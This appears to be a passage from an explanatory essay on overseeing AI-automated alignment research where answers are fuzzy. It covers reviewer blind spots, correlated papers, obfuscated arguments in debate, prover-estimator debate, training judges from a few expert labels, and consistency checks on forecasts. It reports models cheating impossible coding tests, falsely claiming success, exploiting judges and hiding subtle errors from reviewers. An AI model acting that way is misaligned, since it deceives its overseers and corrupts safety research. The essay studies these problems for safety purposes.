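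Reviewers approve work whose errors they can't recognise, so their approval doesn't show that the work is correct. Training on that approval removes the errors reviewers notice and leaves the rest. Suppose an agent's papers contain 80 obvious errors, of which reviewers catch 90%, and 20 subtle ones, of which they catch 10%. Reviewers find 74 errors and miss 26. If training cuts the obvious errors to 2 and leaves the subtle ones alone, reviewers find about 4 and miss 18. Judging by the errors found, the papers look nearly 20 times as reliable, although the number of missed errors has fallen by less than a third. If the agent has also learned that subtle errors get approved, and now makes 40 of them, reviewers miss 36, more than before training.

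Bowkis and colleagues give other reasons reviewers may miss more errors in AI research than in human research. Agents may make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for, such as choosing a file name that reveals a test's purpose to the model taking it. They can also produce more papers than people can read carefully, and may one day use arguments that people can't follow. Current models already produce misleading work. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. But Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that people can still catch many such errors fairly easily, so these figures don't show how many get past review.

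### Ten sound papers and a false conclusion

Papers that are each correct can together create false confidence. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence against scheming but all depend on the same assumption about how models behave. For example, suppose the chance of scheming is initially 50%. If the assumption holds, each study has an 80% chance of a reassuring result when the model isn't scheming and a 40% chance when it is. Ten reassuring results then make the odds against scheming 2¹⁰ to 1 (1,024 to 1), so the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%.

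Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the assumption is false, and that if it is, every study has an 80% chance of a reassuring result whether or not the model is scheming. The same ten results now leave a 9.2% chance of scheming, more than 90 times the earlier figure. More studies of the same kind can't bring it below 9.1%. A reviewer could approve each paper for good reasons and go wrong only by treating the ten as independent.

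Such links can be hard to find. Agents trained against the same judge inherit its biases, reviewers share blind spots, and whole fields share methods. A group of papers can depend on one another even when no two of them seem related. A developer could base the estimate on a few key papers, but would then have to trust whoever chose them.

This limits decomposition, because if a judge splits the safety estimate into narrower questions, some will still be fuzzy, such as how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model reveals about the next agent. Splitting is still worthwhile if people judge the parts more reliably than the whole, but Bowkis and colleagues leave open how often this is true in alignment research. They also argue that existing oversight methods have no satisfactory way to recombine the answers, which are probabilities with unknown correlations. Averaging a rubric's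 verdicts has a similar weakness, but researchers can estimate the correlation between verdicts from reference labels, which don't exist for a question that nobody can answer.

### Leike's optimism and Pfau's reply

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, agrees that this is difficult but is more hopeful. In *Alignment is not solved*, he writes that his team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, even though its oversight research focused on them for much of 2025. His best guess is that the fuzzy tasks the team has labels for don't benefit from reasoning, so its techniques add little.

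Leike doesn't think this has to stop AI from automating alignment research, because researchers can already measure progress in much of the field. One measure is performance gap recovered, the fraction of the gap between a baseline and the best achievable result that a method closes. In another, one model tries to provoke misbehaviour in a second model, and a judge assesses the transcript. By that imperfect measure, Anthropic's models became much better aligned over six months of 2025. Where no measure exists, he suggests writing a rubric, optimising against it, and refining it until it is hard to exploit.

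He also sets a lower target than aligning a superintelligence directly. Developers need a model that is as good at alignment research as they are, and that they trust more than themselves to do it. They could understand this model's work because it would be in their own field. If the model lacked research taste, developers could train it on examples of good taste, let it try many ideas and filter the results, or have it replicate the most interesting findings many times.

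Jacob Pfau, a co-author of the Security Institute's paper, argued in a reply to the post that people can't isolate the fuzzy judgements in research and check them separately. A model that writes a new codebase makes dozens of them, including how to structure the code, what to plot and which patterns to flag, and people couldn't double-check them all. Human science corrects its errors because different groups make different mistakes, and that protection weakens if one model, or a few closely related models, does most of the work. Pfau also expects such errors to become more common as models surpass human abilities, because training will have fewer human examples to draw on and will depend more on people's preferences.

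His reply is strongest against the proposal to replicate findings. Ten replications by copies of one model would reduce random errors, but the copies would probably repeat a shared misjudgement, much as repeated votes from one judge share most of their mistakes. The reply is weaker against Leike's claim that experts can understand human-level work, since an expert could find a bad plotting choice by looking. He and Leike disagree partly about how many such errors experts would find in practice, and neither offers a measurement. Bowkis and colleagues propose an experiment that could provide one, in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team tries to find them with AI help.

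### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

If people can't check every step of an argument, a debate might lead them to the one that matters. In a recursive debate, one model splits its argument into smaller claims, an opponent chooses one to challenge, and the process repeats until a person can judge what is left. For example, to settle a dispute about a large program, the person might only have to check which version of a library it uses. This works only if the opponent knows which claim to challenge.

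In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported that a dishonest debater can often prevent this with an obfuscated argument, in which both debaters know that the conclusion is false but neither can find the faulty step. One of their examples uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody has found its factors. A dishonest debater picks a large number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no factor between 1 and X, and none between X and RSA-2048. At least one claim must be false, but an opponent who could always tell which one could use that ability to find the factors. The opponent can only reply that there is an error somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about an honest argument.

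This example is artificial, and a judge might learn to distrust arguments of this form. But in debates between people about physics problems, Barnes and Christiano found obfuscated arguments that were hard to tell from honest ones. If one step in 100 is wrong, a judge who checks ten at random will find no error 90% of the time, just as if the argument were valid.

### What newer debate protocols claim to solve

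A 2024 protocol called doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem by giving up recursion, so the debater has to write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) point out in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* that for a large program, the debater would have to document how and why every piece of code works, although debate was meant to let people examine only a small part.

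Their own protocol keeps the recursion but changes the opponent's job:

1. The prover splits its claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives each subclaim a probability of being true.
3. The prover chooses a subclaim and says in which direction the estimator's probability is wrong.
4. The debate continues on that subclaim.

The estimator can now respond to a suspected flaw by giving many subclaims low probabilities, without having to find the flaw. The prover then has to show that a particular probability is unreasonable, which it can't reliably do if it has hidden the flaw so well that it can't find it either. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover with comparable computing effort.

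An honest prover is guaranteed to be able to win only if its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims have little effect on the probability of the conclusion. Suppose a conclusion needs all 100 of its subclaims to be true. If each has a 99% chance and they are independent, the conclusion has only a 37% chance. If it instead needs any 60 of the 100, it has at least a 97% chance, however the errors are correlated. The protocol would reject the argument that needs all 100 even if every step were true, because it can't distinguish a correct unstable argument from an obfuscated one. For training a judge, rejecting a correct argument is safer than accepting an obfuscated one, though a policy could then get no credit for correct but unstable reasoning.

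An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and the July 2026 version corrects the definition. The guarantees also assume that human judgement is right about the smallest claims, which Bowkis and colleagues doubt for fuzzy subtasks. Stability doesn't remove the danger of shared assumptions either. If ten papers each have a 10% chance of being wrong, all for the same reason, they are all wrong together, so requiring only six to be right still leaves a 10% chance of failure.

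### Learning from a few expert judgements

Sometimes experts can judge a fuzzy task well but don't have time to judge every answer. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested how much training can achieve with a small number of expert judgements, using stronger models as the experts. In one setting, Qwen3-8B wrote 1,000-word short stories and Claude Opus 4.1 was the expert. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 read proposals for alignment research and planned the best first experiment for each, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. In both, the training judge was built on the same model as the policy.

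They first trained the policies directly on the experts' scores to find out how much improvement was possible. This took on the order of 100,000 expert judgements and raised scores by 39 points out of 100 for stories and 18 for plans. They then replaced the expert with the weaker judge and trained either until the policy began to overoptimise or for a fixed number of steps. At that point they collected new expert feedback on the policy's latest answers, updated the judge and continued training. The table shows how much of these gains each method recovered.

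| How the judge learned | Stories | Plans |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's grading instructions only | 8% | 39% |
| Rubrics based on expert feedback | Up to 35%, with about 50 times fewer judgements | About 35%, with about 30 times fewer |
| Further training on written feedback, smaller budgets | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Further training on written feedback, largest budget | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

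Rubrics helped the judge with stories but not with plans, where it did slightly better with the original instructions. In both settings, most of the gains came in the first round. Once the policy had trained against the judge, rewriting the judge's prompt did little to restore its agreement with the expert. Most of the expert judgements in these runs were used to choose between prompts and check for overoptimisation, so even a method that takes little expert time to correct the judge needs a lot of it to tell whether the correction worked.

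Changing the judge's weights worked much better. The version for stories that used the fewest expert judgements started with 3,000 and added 1,500 after every 500 training steps. But training on too few judgements at the start made the judge agree with the expert less than it had before training.

Written feedback seemed to help far more than scores. When Ye and Benton trained a judge to predict only the expert's scores, with as much data as in the largest budget, the policy began to overoptimise within 200 steps of every update. Judges trained on only the written feedback recovered about 80% of the gain, as much as judges that received both. However, the judge trained only on scores also gave its own scores without reasoning first, and policies exploited judges that didn't reason first in Liu and colleagues' experiments too. A fairer comparison would include a judge that reasons but learns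 only from the expert's scores.

Ye and Benton also made a comparison that was missing for DeepSeekMath-V2 by restarting the story policy from scratch with judges from different rounds. The judges from the second and third rounds helped it recover the full gain, but the judge from the first round didn't. Although all three agreed with the expert about equally on the untrained policy's stories, the later judges agreed more than the first after several hundred steps of training. This suggests that feedback on the policy's newer answers helped. The later judges had also seen more feedback, so the amount may explain part of the difference.

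Measuring the judge's agreement with the expert helped to choose between similar judges but didn't reliably predict the results of training. A formula based on how the judge's and expert's scores would change the policy usually predicted improvement, even while the expert's score was falling.

Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, on two tasks. They also treat the expert's scores as the truth, so the method makes good judgement cheaper but can't correct the expert's mistakes. If Opus 4.5 overrates one kind of experiment plan, the judge learns to overrate it too, which raises the performance gap recovered.

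### Checking whether answers fit together

Some mistakes are visible without an expert. Suppose a model gives a 30% chance that insects are conscious and, when asked separately, a 40% chance that they are conscious and feel pain. At least one answer is wrong, because the second claim can't be true unless the first is. For any two claims:

P(A) ≥ P(A and B)

As *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) explains, this rule still applies when the questions come up in different conversations.

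Cooper and colleagues used rules like this to build ACCoRD (Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains), the consistency test in their conceptual reasoning index. ACCoRD contains nearly 14,000 constraints of 18 types, on probabilities or preferences. Models wrote the constraints and an automated process checked them. The index counts only the 567 that the researchers then checked and approved. They consider inconsistent answers to a set of questions a good reason not to trust a model's reasoning about those questions.

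Consistent answers aren't a good reason to trust a judge. A model that gives 95% to A and 90% to "A and B" obeys the rule that "A and B" can't be more likely than A, even if A is false. A model could even satisfy every rule of probability by giving 100% to everything true in an imaginary world and 0% to everything else. Ten papers with the same false assumption may also agree with each other perfectly.

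Caspar Oesterheld, one of LMCA's creators, tested whether more consistent judges also tend to judge better. He had models reword critiques from LMCA and approved 398 of the rewordings himself. He then compared how much each judge's scores changed after rewording with how badly it ranked the original critiques. A judge could look consistent by giving everything nearly the same score, so he divided each judge's score changes by the overall spread of its scores.

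Across 32 models, the correlation between inconsistency and ranking errors was 0.38, or 0.19 with one extreme outlier included. This may only reflect that more capable models are both more consistent and better at ranking. Comparing different prompts on a single model avoids that problem and is closer to training a judge to be consistent. The correlation was 0.24 across 116 combinations of prompt and sampling temperature for GPT-5 Nano, which accounts for only about 6% of the variation, and 0.03 across 105 combinations for Claude Haiku 3. Noisy measurements probably lowered these correlations, but a policy trained on a reward this weakly related to good judgement could easily become more consistent without becoming more accurate. Scale alone may not fix inconsistency either. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) found that larger models are sometimes less consistent, though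 it cautions that this doesn't make them worse reasoners overall.

### Consistent forecasts and accurate ones

Forecasting provides a clearer test because the answers eventually become known. Suppose a model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. These forecasts conflict because any win by at least 5% is also a win by at least 1%. Setting both to 45% is the smallest change that removes the conflict. This lowers the average squared error whatever happens, but if the candidate wins by 6%, the error falls only from 0.305 to 0.3025, because the rule can only detect that the forecasts conflict and not that both were too low.

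In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) compared several ways to correct GPT-5.1's forecasts. For each question, they generated related ones, such as its opposite or a broader version, and had GPT-5.1 forecast them all. They then trained a smaller model to produce better forecasts from GPT-5.1's forecasts and reasoning. They rewarded it for accuracy on questions with known outcomes, for consistency, and for staying close to the original forecasts. The Brier score in the table is the average squared error, so a negative change is an improvement.

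| Correction | Change in Brier score | Reduction in inconsistency |
|---|---|---|
| Language model without training for the task | +3.98% | 100% |
| Adjusting the numbers to fit the rules | −2.79% | 100% |
| Averaging ten forecasts of the same question | −6.57% | 42–53% |
| Trained model | −9.32% | 83–86% |

Two methods removed every measured inconsistency, but one of them made the forecasts less accurate. Averaging ten forecasts improved accuracy more than either method did, without using the consistency rules. When Yuan and colleagues withheld the forecaster's reasoning from the trained model, its improvement shrank to 2.67%. The most successful correction therefore used the reasoning and known outcomes as well as consistency, but a judge of philosophical arguments has no known outcomes to learn from.

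### Generalising from questions with answers

A developer could instead train a judge where answers are known and hope that it also improves where they aren't. Yuan and colleagues tested a limited version of this. They trained a model on questions that had resolved before March 2026, and its forecasts improved for questions released between May and July. The improvement carried over to new events, but these were still forecasting questions with definite outcomes.

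Moving from crisp tasks to fuzzy ones is a bigger step, and the evidence is mixed. Training on reasoning questions made Xu, Zhou and colleagues' judge worse at assessing ordinary chat. Cooper and colleagues report that scores on their index have risen roughly linearly since late 2024, so newer models are better at conceptual reasoning. But those models also differ in size, data and human feedback, so the trend doesn't show how much of the improvement came from training on known answers. Progress is also uneven. Claude Fable 5 correctly answers 98% of the index's 407 multiple-choice questions on decision theory, but no model is that close to the ceiling on LMCA.

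Good performance on some fuzzy tasks can also be misleading. Bowkis and colleagues note that models write well, but they could have learned this from direct feedback, since people can judge writing fairly reliably. For tasks that people judge badly, researchers can't measure whether training has carried over, because that would require reliable judgements they don't have. For example, a model trained to predict the results of honesty tests might get very good at it without getting any better at designing a test that reveals dishonesty.

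Bowkis and colleagues suggest two kinds of task that could stand in for the unmeasurable ones. In the first, specialists know how to assess the work but the people supervising the model don't, so the specialists can later check what the supervisors taught it. The second uses research completed after the model's training data ends, and the findings serve as the answer key. Both could show whether a judge trained on easy cases becomes more accurate on cases its supervisors can't assess, but somebody must already have solved those cases.
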